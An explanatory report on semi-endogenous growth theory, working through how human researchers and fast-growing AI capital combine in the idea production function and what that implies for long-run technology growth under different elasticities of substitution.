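# Long-run growth when human researchers and AI capital grow at different rates

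## How researchers and ideas determine long-run growth

Semi-endogenous growth theory attributes the long-run rise in living standards to the discovery of new ideas, and says the pace of discovery depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. In Robert Solow's older growth theory, technical progress comes from outside the model. The newer theory is "endogenous" because research within the model produces that progress, and "semi" because the long-run growth rate still depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford University, set out the theory in the 1990s and has written several of its standard accounts.

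Economists now also use the theory to think about artificial intelligence, since machines that do research can multiply much faster than people. This report first describes the version with only human researchers, because the versions with machines keep most of its parts.

### Why ideas differ from other inputs

Most inputs to production are rival, meaning that when one person is using them, nobody else can. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) compares computers with the code of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same code at once, so somebody has to write it only once. Economists call goods like this code nonrival, and Paul Romer received a Nobel Prize in 2018 for putting them at the centre of growth theory.

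Nonrivalry leads to increasing returns to scale, by an argument about copying. Suppose a company wants to double its output of computer chips, an example from Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*. It can build a second factory identical to the first and hire identical workers. Output doubles, and nobody has had to invent the chip again. Write A for the stock of ideas and X for all the rival inputs together. Then

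F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X), and therefore F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X).

Doubling the rival inputs alone doubles output, so doubling the ideas as well must more than double it. The design in a blueprint is a nonrival idea, while the paper copies and the training of the engineers who read them are rival inputs.

Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas because more workers can use an idea without making it less useful to each of them. For capital, the amount per person matters, since a machine shared among twice as many workers does each of them half as much good. In the simplest model, each production worker makes A units of output, so income per person is A times the fraction of people who work in production. If A measures how much technology multiplies each person's work, income per person still ends up growing at the same rate as A when the model includes factories and equipment.

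A larger population should then, other things equal, end up richer, because it contains more people who might have ideas. Other things are almost never equal, and the closest thing to a clean test that Jones reports is Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions that rising seas cut off from one another around 10,000 BC. When European ships reconnected them around 1500, their ranking by technology matched their ranking by population. Eurasia with Africa came first, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, whose people had died out. Five cases are weak evidence, and the regions differed in many ways besides population. Modern countries are even worse test cases, because places like Luxembourg and Singapore rely mostly on ideas from elsewhere. The relevant population is the combined population of all countries that contribute to frontier research.

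### The idea production function

The core of the theory is one equation for the flow of new ideas:

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^φ

E is the effective research input. When only people do research, E equals L, the number of human researchers. The constant δ only sets the units.

The exponent λ measures how much the flow of ideas rises when more people do research at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of ideas. Duplicated work puts λ below 1. For example, two laboratories may race to develop the same vaccine, in which case the second adds little. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the flow of ideas by only 41%.

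The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect researchers' ability to find new ideas. It is above zero when past discoveries make new ones easier to find, as calculus did for physicists. Economists call this effect "standing on shoulders". φ is below zero when the obvious ideas are found first and the remaining ones are harder to find. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. When φ is zero, the two effects cancel, and a researcher finds the same number of new ideas regardless of how many have already been found.

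Growth depends on the percentage rise in A, and a constant number of new ideas is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. So percentage gains become harder to achieve whenever φ is below 1, even when past discoveries help researchers find new ones. The quantity 1 − φ, which Jones writes as β in the 2021 paper, measures how quickly they become harder. The running example uses λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3.1 (so φ = −2.1), close to what Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy. With these values, once technology has doubled, the same percentage growth takes about 8.6 (2^3.1) times as many researchers.

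### Deriving the long-run growth rate

To get the growth rate of technology, g, divide both sides of the equation by A:

g = (dA/dt)/A = δ × L^λ / A^(1 − φ)

More researchers push g up through the numerator. A larger stock of ideas pulls it down through the denominator. Now let the number of researchers grow at a constant rate n. The numerator then grows at λn and the denominator at (1 − φ)g, so the growth rate of g itself is the difference between them:

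(dg/dt)/g = λn − (1 − φ) × g

When g is high, the right-hand side is negative and g falls. When g is low, it rises. It comes to rest where the right-hand side is zero:

g = λn/(1 − φ)

In the example, the number of researchers grows 1% a year, and technology growth settles at 1%/3.1 = 0.32% a year. Technology then takes about 215 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2% a year, roughly the historical growth rate of American income per person.

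Edmund Phelps and William Nordhaus had already derived the link between population growth and income growth in the 1960s. Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result", though it is what one would expect with increasing returns. The returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ), measure how much technology eventually rises when research input rises by 1%, here 0.32%. The long-run growth rate is r times the growth rate of research input.

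An economy is on a balanced growth path when every quantity in it grows at a constant rate and could do so forever. The rates may differ, as in the example, where researchers grow at 1% and technology at 0.32%. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, prove that such a path exists and is unique in a version of the model with physical capital and research spending, and that population growth drives it. They also find that if past ideas hinder new ones strongly enough, the economy can fail to reach the path and swing between periods of high and low innovation. They describe the parameter values behind the more complex cycles as a theoretical stress test. The cycles arise in a model that moves in discrete periods and lets old knowledge become obsolete. The equation above has neither feature, and g approaches its resting point smoothly for any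 φ below 1, including the example's −2.1.

### Level effects and growth effects

Suppose a government doubles the share of the population that does research and keeps it there. The long-run growth rate stays at 0.32%, because its formula depends on n, λ and φ but not on the research share. At first, the number of researchers doubles and, with λ = 1, technology growth doubles too, to 0.65% a year. But as ideas accumulate faster, the remaining ones become harder to find, and growth slows. By the time it has returned to 0.32%, technology is 2^(1/3.1) = 1.25 times as high as it would have been without the policy, and this 25% lead is permanent. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect.

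Level effects can take a long time to play out. The solution in Jones's 2021 paper implies that half of the extra growth in this example is gone after about 40 years. The extra growth fades sooner when research grows faster. In Jones's own illustration, with 1 − φ = 3, half is gone after around a decade because he sets long-run growth at 1%, which requires research to grow 3% a year.

A society can keep growing faster by raising the share of its people who do research only until everyone is a researcher. That limit is a long way off. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers among more than 7 billion people, and he expects China, India and women long shut out of science to supply many more. A sevenfold rise in the number of researchers would eventually lift incomes by a factor of about 1.9 if r is one third. This would be a large one-time gain, spread over a century or more.

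Better researchers instead of more of them run into a similar ceiling. If each year of schooling raises a person's productivity by 5%, twenty years of it make a researcher better by a fixed amount, and the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no better again. For quality to grow without limit, people whose parents had twice the skill would have to learn twice as much in each hour of study. Robert Lucas built a well-known model on an assumption of this type, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for it. Population is different, since people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. With the share and the schooling of researchers both up against limits, their number can in the end grow only as fast as the population, and n becomes population growth. (Many countries now face constant or shrinking populations, which changes the result.)

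### When ideas do not get harder to find

The first models of research-driven growth, which Romer, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, and Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman published around 1990, in effect set φ = 1. The stock of ideas then drops out of the growth equation:

g = δ × L^λ

A constant number of researchers now sustains constant growth forever, even without population growth. If λ = 1, a subsidy that doubles their number doubles the growth rate permanently. Economists call these models fully endogenous because policy can change the long-run growth rate. The problem is that if the number of researchers, L, rises 1% a year, the growth rate also rises 1% a year, doubling every 70 years without limit.

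Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts this, and modified Romer's model to fit. Between 1950 and 1993, the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States grew more than eightfold. With φ = 1 and λ = 1, the growth rate should have risen eightfold too. Even with λ = 1/2, it should have nearly tripled. American income per person instead grew by an average of 2.2% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.7% a year after 1970.

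Other economists tried to preserve the fully endogenous result by spreading researchers over a growing number of products, so that research per product stays constant. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to population. Growth accelerates again if the number of products grows more slowly than population, and policy loses its permanent effect on growth if it grows faster. Jones also concedes that the aggregate data could not rule out a φ of, say, 0.95, which would behave much like 1 for a long time. Bloom and colleagues later measured an economy-wide φ far below that.

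### Why past growth was faster than the long-run rate

A long-run rate of 0.32% is far below the 2% growth that the United States has had. If population growth is the only lasting source of growth, the rest must have come from temporary sources, and Jones attributes it to level effects that followed one another for decades. His rough accounting for the United States since the 1950s divides the 2% as follows.

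| Source of growth in income per person | Percentage points a year | Why it cannot last |
|---|---|---|
| Rising education | 0.5 | Nobody can spend more than a lifetime in school |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot pass 100% |
| Less misallocation of workers and capital | 0.3 | It stops once everything is in its best use |
| A rising share of people in research | 0.7 | The share cannot pass 100% |
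| Population growth | 0.3 | No built-in limit |

Educational attainment rose by slightly under a year per decade through the twentieth century. The misallocation entry mainly reflects the decline in discrimination against women and Black Americans. That discrimination had kept talented people out of jobs they would have done well.

*Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) explains why American growth did not visibly fade even though much of it came from temporary causes. A single rise in the share of workers doing research gives a burst of growth that dies away. But the American share roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, from about a quarter of a percent to three quarters of a percent, and schooling also rose steadily. A steady series of such increases can hold growth constant, well above the sustainable rate, for as long as the increases continue. Jones calls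 this a constant growth path, to distinguish it from a balanced growth path. The paper attributes about 80% of postwar growth to these transitions and under 20% to population growth.

The exact split is uncertain. In the 2021 version, Jones uses a rough figure for misallocation and calls the whole exercise back-of-the-envelope. He also sets r to one third instead of estimating it, and this choice determines the split between research share and population. A higher r would attribute more past growth to population growth and imply more future growth from it. The qualitative point is more robust, because four of the five sources of growth have ceilings whatever their size. In the running example, if the research share stopped rising today, idea-driven growth would fall from about 1% a year toward 0.32%, covering half that distance in about 28 years.

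All of this assumes that people do the research. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will push growth above its 2% trend, though he expects the tasks that still need humans to slow the acceleration. In the running example, AI capital, the machines that do research work, grows 20% a year while the number of human researchers grows 1%. The formula gives growth of 0.32% a year if people do all the research (n = 1%) and 6.5% if machines do (n = 20%). What should replace n when both do part of it?

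## Choosing how AI capital enters research

When AI capital contributes to research, the growth rate of effective research input, E, replaces n in the formula. To calculate that rate, a modeller needs a measure of AI capital, M, and a rule for combining it with the number of human researchers, L.

### What to count

In a growth model, M should measure how much research work the running AI systems do, preferably in the same unit as L, so that one unit of M does the work of one human researcher. Chips are easier to count, but a new chip does far more calculation than an old one. Computing power, in operations per second, corrects for this but leaves out software, and a better program gets more research out of the same chip.

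*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) makes a rough conversion of this kind, starting from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If AI software were as capable and as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years, a continuous rate of 83% a year, which is much faster than the 20% in the running example. The conversion depends heavily on the assumption that AI software matches the brain, and most of those chips do work other than research.

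Even within an AI laboratory, only inference compute, which runs finished AI systems, supplies research labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates it from the compute that trains new systems and the compute that runs experiments. Chips that run experiments are more like laboratory equipment, which human and artificial researchers both need.

The choice of unit for AI capital can reverse a result. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies combined staff with research computing between 2014 and 2024. They found that staff and computing were substitutes when they counted raw computing power, but complements when they counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models the companies could run. In both cases, the share of spending that went to wages fell.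 Raw computing was getting cheaper relative to wages, so the companies were switching to the cheaper input. But the leading models were growing so fast that the cost of one full-size experiment rose faster than wages, so the companies were spending a larger share on experiments even as these became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing and assumed it was always one third of training computing. The second result is weaker because this assumption fixes the number of experiments.

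### Hardware, software and double counting

AI capital is the product of two things that grow for different reasons:

M = C × Q

C is the amount of computing hardware, and Q is how much research each unit of hardware performs with the current software. Hardware is rival but software is nonrival, so a better program raises the output of every chip that runs it. M is the product of C and Q, so its continuous growth rate is the sum of theirs. If hardware grows 12% a year and software efficiency grows 8%, M grows 20%.

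Software is also an idea, and ideas already have a place in the equation, in A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a common model of AI research in which A measures only the efficiency of AI software. AI labour is then C × A, and putting this in place of E gives

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^φ = δ × C^λ × A^(λ + φ).

A correctly enters the equation twice. It enters once with exponent λ, because better software enlarges the artificial workforce, and once with exponent φ, which keeps its earlier meaning. Multiplying M by A is a mistake, however, if the measure of M already includes software. In the example with 12% and 8%, this would count the 8% twice and make AI capital grow 28% a year instead of 20%.

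In a model of the whole economy, A covers all technology, of which AI software is a small part. The running example takes the 20% as given, and that figure already includes software, so A should not multiply M. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models separate research sectors, where advances in one raise research productivity in the others. This suits models in which research improves the software.

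Estimates of φ create a subtler overlap. Economists have estimated φ by comparing technology growth with the number of human researchers. Those researchers had better computers every year, so the estimates already include some of the computers' contribution. A model that adds computers as a separate input counts that contribution again unless it uses a lower φ. The overlap is probably small for past decades, when computers did little research on their own.

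Measuring M in researcher-equivalents also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord has a related reservation that models based on efficiency describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, and leave out AI systems becoming able to do new things. Tadepalli proposes tracking efficiency (output per unit of computing on tasks that AI can already do) separately from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all). M then measures only efficiency and hardware, while capability affects how M combines with L.

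### Three ways to combine people and machines

The simplest rule adds the two inputs:

E = L + M

Here people and machines are perfect substitutes, so a laboratory without any people would still make discoveries. Whitfill and Wu use this form for a future AI that can do everything a human researcher can. They add the number of AI copies that the available hardware can run to the number of human researchers.

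The Cobb-Douglas form multiplies the inputs:

E = L^(1 − s) × M^s

Both inputs are now essential, because E is zero if either is zero, but more AI capital can always make up for fewer researchers. With s = 0.5, a laboratory that lost half its researchers could restore its research input by doubling its AI capital, and could do so again after the next halving. This form suits research in which people remain useful but never become a hard limit.

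Both rules are special cases of the constant-elasticity form, usually shortened to CES:

E = [(1 − a) × L^ρ + a × M^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches infinity, E becomes a weighted sum of the two inputs, and as σ approaches 1, the form becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, people and machines are complements, and the scarcer input limits the total. For example, if σ = 0.5, a = 0.5, and L and M start equal, even an unlimited supply of machines would only double E. Research behaves this way if some steps can only be done by people.

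AI's input share, s, is the percentage rise in E from a 1% rise in M. In each form it follows from differentiating E:

- Perfect substitutes: s = M/(L + M)
- Cobb-Douglas: s is the exponent on M, and it stays constant
- CES: s = a × M^ρ / [(1 − a) × L^ρ + a × M^ρ]

The share matters because, at any moment, E grows at (1 − s) × n + s × m, the average of the two growth rates weighted by how much each input contributes at the margin. In the running example, where people and machines do equal amounts of work at the start, the share changes as follows.

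| Form | σ | s at the start | s after 10 years | s after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | infinite | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| CES, substitutes | 2 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| CES, complements | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

All four rows assume the same amount of AI capital and the same number of human researchers. After 20 years, there are about 45 units of AI capital per human researcher. Further growth in research then comes almost entirely from AI capital if the two are substitutes, but an extra unit of AI capital adds almost nothing if they are complements.

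Models can also nest one form inside another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines human thinking with digital software into one input and physical labour with machinery into another, and treats the two as complements. Whitfill and Wu add human and artificial researchers together, then combine the total with experimental computing in a CES form. In a nested model, a machine can replace a scientist's thinking without replacing the telescope that either would need.

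### Research as a set of tasks

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, gives the CES form a foundation by treating research as a long list of tasks. Without the task list, the form has no obvious counterpart in a laboratory and its weight a looks arbitrary. The paper's examples of tasks that technology has already changed include obtaining data, ordering supplies, solving mathematical problems and sequencing genomes. Once machines can do a task, one unit of capital replaces one unit of labour in it, while tasks that machines cannot do use only labour.

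A machine can be a perfect substitute for a person within a task even when different tasks are complements. For example, a sequencing machine can replace the technician who used to read out DNA by hand, but the extra sequences from more machines are of little use without a biologist to decide which genomes to compare.

Suppose machines do a share b of the tasks and people do the rest, and each group spreads its effort evenly. Every automated task then gets M/b units of machine work, and every other task gets L/(1 − b) units of human work. Combining the tasks with elasticity σ gives

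E = [b × (M/b)^ρ + (1 − b) × (L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ).

This is the CES form again, with weights that now depend on the share of tasks automated. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, not how well a machine performs any single task.

The formula holds only if people have no reason to work on tasks that machines can do. Trammell and Korinek show that this requires at least as much capital per automated task as labour per human task, or M/b ≥ L/(1 − b). If L and M are equal, the condition holds until machines can do half the tasks. Beyond that point, automated tasks would get less capital than human tasks get labour, so some people return to automated tasks until every task gets the same amount of work. Tadepalli shows that research input is then L + M. Machines and people are therefore perfect substitutes when the share of tasks machines can do is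 large enough relative to the supply of machines, even if machines can't do every task. In that case, perfect substitution ends once there are enough machines to meet the condition again.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, E is proportional to a geometric average of the amounts of work done on each task, so its logarithm is an ordinary average:

log E = b × log(M/b) + (1 − b) × log(L/(1 − b)) + constant

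A 1% rise in M raises the work on every automated task by 1%. Those tasks make up a share b of the average, so E rises by b%. AI's input share, s, therefore equals b, the share of tasks automated. If some tasks matter more than others, b has to be a weighted share.

With any other elasticity, the two shares differ. Suppose machines do 80% of research tasks, σ is 0.5, and there are 45 units of AI capital per researcher. The formula then gives s = 0.26. AI capital is so plentiful that the machines' tasks no longer limit research, and most of the gain from further effort comes from the 20% of tasks that people still do. So a survey finding that AI does 80% of the tasks in a laboratory would justify setting s to 0.8 only if the tasks also combined in the Cobb-Douglas way.

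The list of tasks can also change. Trammell and Korinek point out that new kinds of work keep appearing, so measuring automation against today's list can make full automation look closer than it is. They add that new tasks cannot protect human work forever, because once machines match every underlying human ability, they can do those tasks too.

### Whether λ and φ carry over to AI

Economists estimated λ and φ from human research, and modellers often apply those estimates to machines. For example, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and 1 − φ = 2.4 to project technical progress from a rapidly growing number of AI researchers. These values give returns to research of 0.31, almost the same as the running example's 0.32.

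Research may have higher returns with AI because a developer can run more copies of its best system without lowering average quality. As a larger share of the population goes into research, the average ability of human researchers may fall, since the most gifted people tend to be there already. Headcounts then overstate the growth of research input, which makes the estimated returns too low. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu that estimates r at about 0.6 after removing the effect of this decline, compared with the usual figure of about one third. On that estimate, any given growth in E would produce nearly twice as much long-run growth in technology.

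AI capital may also benefit from being combined into larger systems. Human research grows by adding separate brains that communicate slowly, while computing power can also go into larger, closely connected systems, which might duplicate less work. If ideas get harder to find partly because no human mind can hold enough of them at once, a larger system might also face a lower 1 − φ. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is backed by measurement.

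Duplication could also get worse, because copies of one AI system share the same training and may try the same approaches to a problem. If they do, the thousandth copy adds little. The nearest evidence comes from scientists who use AI tools. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports a finding by Hao and colleagues that these scientists publish about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied has narrowed by 4.6%. The narrowing is small compared with the difference in output, and people who adopt AI may have been more productive anyway. Hill and Stein found the opposite tendency after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. Basic research on proteins whose structure had been unknown increased relative to research on those already mapped.

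Trammell and Korinek describe two further limits. Some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones, which could cap the growth rate no matter how many researchers there are. Research may also depend on information that only the wider economy produces, such as what people learn while doing their jobs, and extra virtual researchers would not supply it.

Existing data identify the ratio λ/(1 − φ) more precisely than either parameter alone. The long-run growth rate depends only on this ratio, but the immediate response to a sudden rise in research input depends on λ itself. Suppose AI multiplies E by ten. With λ = 1 and 1 − φ = 3.1, technology growth at first rises tenfold. With λ = 0.5 and 1 − φ = 1.55, it at first rises only 3.2-fold, although in both cases technology eventually becomes 2.1 times as high as it would otherwise have been. The running example's λ = 1 assumes no duplication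 of research, which is optimistic for a workforce of identical copies. Nobody has yet observed an economy in which machines do most of the research, so λ in particular is worth varying.

### When automation changes the choice of projects

In all the forms above, more research input means more ideas. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, automation also affects what kind of ideas firms look for. Firms innovate by combining existing ideas. Combinations of distant ideas, such as the methods of physics and the problems of finance, succeed less often but add more to knowledge. The paper combines research tasks in Cobb-Douglas form and varies the share of them that AI does.

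More automation makes distant combinations easier, which at first encourages firms to attempt them. But it also helps their competitors. A successful firm earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation displaces it, and a distant combination gives rivals more opportunities to displace the firm. With enough automation, firms can therefore prefer smaller, safer steps.

In the main simulation, the distance between combined ideas peaks when AI does about 80% of tasks, yet knowledge growth keeps rising because innovations arrive more often. In an alternative simulation, distant ideas open up more opportunities for rivals and new firms crowd each other less. Distance then peaks at about 25% automation, and automation beyond about 70% slows knowledge growth. Aghion and colleagues raise the similar possibility that faster displacement by rivals could discourage firms from paying for the human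 part of research.

The slowdown depends on assumed parameter values, and Bazzichi and colleagues do not find it in their main case. Their main model also holds the price of AI constant relative to wages, so it leaves out the change in relative price that drives the running example, in which AI capital grows far faster than the number of people.

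## Solving for growth when each input has its own fixed rate

The number of researchers grows at a constant rate, n, and the amount of AI capital grows at a different constant rate, m, so the mix of the two keeps changing. To find long-run growth, a modeller first works out how fast effective research input, E, grows at a given moment, and then what mix the two inputs approach over time.

### Growth at one moment

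AI's input share, s, measures how strongly E responds to AI capital, so the extra machines add s × m to the growth of E. In the additive, Cobb-Douglas and CES forms alike, raising both inputs by 1% raises E by exactly 1%. A 1% rise in L alone must therefore contribute the remaining 1 − s. Adding the two contributions gives

g_E = s × m + (1 − s) × n.

In the running example, E grows 2.9% a year when s is 0.1 and 10.5% a year when s is 0.5.

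Economists have long used the same identity, which goes back to Solow, to divide an economy's growth between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply it to American business since 1950. Capital became 1.0% less effective each year, and labour 2.3% more effective. Weighting these rates by the shares of income that went to capital (35%) and labour (65%) gives productivity growth of about 1.2% a year. Income shares equal the input shares if markets are competitive. By the same reasoning, the fraction of a research budget that goes to AI capital is a rough measure of s.

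The identity holds whatever the elasticity of substitution, σ, but a measured s is only good for the moment of measurement.

### How AI's input share drifts

The odds, s/(1 − s), are easier to follow over time than s itself. In the CES form they are

s/(1 − s) = [a/(1 − a)] × (M/L)^ρ, with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The ratio M/L grows at m − n, and raising it to the power ρ multiplies that growth rate by ρ. The odds therefore grow at

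(m − n) × (σ − 1)/σ.

The sign depends on σ because an extra machine adds less research, relative to an extra researcher, as machines become more plentiful. When AI capital per researcher rises by 1%, this relative contribution falls by 1/σ percent. If σ = 2, it falls by 0.5%, which is less than the 1% rise in quantity, so AI's share rises. If σ = 0.5, it falls by 2%, so AI's share shrinks. Aghion and colleagues connect the case of complements with Baumol's cost disease. As farming became far more productive, food became cheap, but people bought only a little more of it, so agriculture's share of the economy fell towards zero.

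Something similar has happened to computers. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of American business income earned by computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same years. They read this as a sign that σ is below 1.

The odds fell slowly, though, by about 1.5% a year. If computing outgrew other inputs by 20% a year, the drift formula would put σ at about 0.93, close to the Cobb-Douglas case. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for the elasticity between tasks. A plausible reason for the gap is that computers kept taking over new tasks, which raised their share and hid part of the decline. The figures also cover business in general, so they are only indirect evidence about research.

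### The faster rate, the slower rate or an average

When AI capital grows faster than human researchers (m > n), the long-run growth rate of research input depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is above 1, AI's share approaches 1 and research input ends up growing at m. If σ is below 1, AI's share falls towards 0 and research input ends up growing at n. If σ equals 1, the shares stay constant and research input keeps growing at its initial weighted average of m and n. If human researchers are the faster-growing input, the same results hold with the roles reversed.

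| | σ above 1 (substitutes) | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ below 1 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m above n | m | s × m + (1 − s) × n | n |
| m equal to n | n | n | n |
| m below n | n | s × m + (1 − s) × n | m |

The entries are long-run growth rates of E. Multiplying them by the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), gives long-run technology growth. In each row, E grows at the faster of the two input rates if the inputs are substitutes and at the slower if they are complements.

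Suppose three economies differ only in σ, and AI's input share is 0.1 in each today. Research input grows 2.9% a year in all three, so nobody could tell them apart by their current growth. Where AI can substitute for researchers, technology growth eventually reaches 20%/3.1 = 6.5% a year, and technology doubles every 11 years. In the Cobb-Douglas economy, technology growth settles at 2.9%/3.1 = 0.94% a year. Where AI and researchers are complements, it settles at 1%/3.1 = 0.32%, the same rate as without AI capital.

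Estimates of σ do not settle which economy is the right one. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 with raw computing power and at −0.10 with full-size experiments. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that neither input can replace the other. In the running example, data from the same set of companies therefore imply long-run growth of either 6.5% or 0.32%.

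The case in the bottom row of the table could also matter in practice. If research needs full-size experiments, and each new generation of models makes them more expensive about as fast as computing budgets grow, the number of experiments may grow more slowly than the number of researchers. If researchers and experiments are complements, experiments would then limit research, and hiring more people would not change the long-run growth rate.

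#### Cobb-Douglas in practice

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) finds that a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.2 on computing and 0.8 on labour fits five decades of AI research output reasonably well. Computing grew much faster than staff over that period, so the fit with a constant exponent is some evidence against a strong drift. But the paper leaves open how much computing went to AI research, and a different data series could favour a different σ. In the running example, s = 0.2 would give long-run technology growth of 1.5% a year.

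Cobb-Douglas also makes it easy to calculate the effect of one input slowing down. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It estimates that halving the growth of computing would slow this progress by about 45%, not 50%, because research staff would keep growing. Computing has an unusually large weight in this estimate because it also trains the models directly. In the running example with s = 0.1, halving m to 10% would cut long-run growth by 34% under Cobb-Douglas. The cut would be 50% if the inputs were substitutes and zero if they were complements.

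#### What complements still gain

Fast-growing AI capital still helps when people are the bottleneck, but only temporarily. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* argues that the same holds for the whole economy, where the task with the slowest productivity growth determines the long-run growth rate, but partial automation can bring a temporary period of fast growth.

The temporary gain is modest when m is fixed at 20%. With σ = 0.5 and an initial share of 0.5, research input at first grows 10.5% a year, but even unlimited AI capital can at most double what the human researchers achieve. Technology growth starts at 0.32%, peaks at about 0.57% after about 17 years, and then falls back. Technology ends up 2^(1/3.1) = 1.25 times as high as it would have been without the extra AI capital, which is a level effect. With an initial share of 0.1, the permanent gain is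 only about 3.5%.

Growth does not become explosive here when human researchers and AI capital are substitutes (σ above 1). Aghion and colleagues find that σ above 1 leads to infinite output in finite time under fairly general conditions, but in their model a growing economy buys more and more capital. When m stays at 20%, technology growth cannot settle above 6.5%.

### When the weighted average is a balanced growth path

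A common mistake is to put today's weighted average into the long-run formula and call the result a balanced growth path. *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* contains an example. It examines human researchers and AI capital that are perfect substitutes and grow at fixed rates, and correctly derives that the faster input dominates. The same proposition then adds that "more generally" technology grows at λ/(1 − φ) times the average of n and m, weighted by research shares. But the accompanying proof has AI's share moving to 0 or 1 unless m equals n, so no balanced path exists in between. (The appendix is visibly a draft. A later proof breaks off to remark that its algebra contradicts the claim it is meant to establish.)

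To see how far a given average is from a balanced path, calculate how fast it changes. Since g_E = n + s × (m − n), and s changes at s(1 − s) times the growth rate of the odds,

dg_E/dt = s(1 − s) × (m − n)² × (σ − 1)/σ.

On a balanced growth path, the growth rate of research input, g_E, must be constant. It is constant if σ = 1, if m = n, or if one input already accounts for all of the research at the margin. Otherwise, it rises over time if the inputs are substitutes and falls if they are complements, whichever input grows faster. It changes fastest when s is 0.5. With perfect substitutes in the running example, g_E is then 10.5% and rising by 0.9 percentage points a year. The long-run formula would give technology growth of 3.4%, but this economy never settles at that rate.

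Readers can also use this to check published results. If the inputs grow at different rates and a model's long-run growth rate depends on AI's initial share, the model has to be Cobb-Douglas. With any other elasticity, the initial share affects only how long the transition takes.

Le Van and colleagues give a correct example of a balanced path with unequal rates. In their baseline, the number of researchers grows 2% a year and research spending grows 1.9%. Each has an exponent of 0.4 in the idea production function, so λ totals 0.8 and the two inputs have equal weight. Their average growth rate is 1.95%, so with 1 − φ = 1.2, knowledge grows at 0.8 × 1.95%/1.2 = 1.3% a year. Knowledge can keep growing at this rate because the function is Cobb-Douglas.

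Most growth models can reach a balanced path without Cobb-Douglas because their capital adjusts. In the usual case, which Trammell and Korinek describe, people save a constant fraction of output and technology raises only the effectiveness of labour. Capital eventually grows at the same rate as effective labour, and the shares stop changing. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, cite Hirofumi Uzawa's underlying theorem that, outside the Cobb-Douglas case, a balanced path requires that technology does not, on net, make capital more effective. In the running example, m stays at 20% whatever happens to output, so nothing makes the two inputs grow at the same rate.

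Continued automation could in principle offset the drift by moving tasks from people to machines. But shares would stay constant only if automation slowed at exactly the right pace, a condition Aghion and colleagues call "very much a knife-edge".

### How long the drift takes

The odds grow at a constant rate, so the time to go from one share to another is

time = log(final odds/initial odds) / [(m − n) × (σ − 1)/σ],

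where log is the natural logarithm. Going from a share of 1% to 50% means raising the odds 99-fold, and log 99 is about 4.6. With perfect substitutes in the running example, the odds grow 19% a year and the change takes 4.6/0.19 = 24 years. If σ = 2, they grow half as fast and it takes 48 years.

| σ | Growth of the odds per year | Change in AI's input share | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | +19% | 1% to 50% | 24 |
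| 2.58 | +11.6% | 1% to 50% | 39 |
| 2 | +9.5% | 1% to 50% | 48 |
| 1.1 | +1.7% | 1% to 50% | 266 |
| 1 | 0 | none | never |
| 0.9 | −2.1% | 50% to 1% | 218 |
| 0.5 | −19% | 50% to 1% | 24 |
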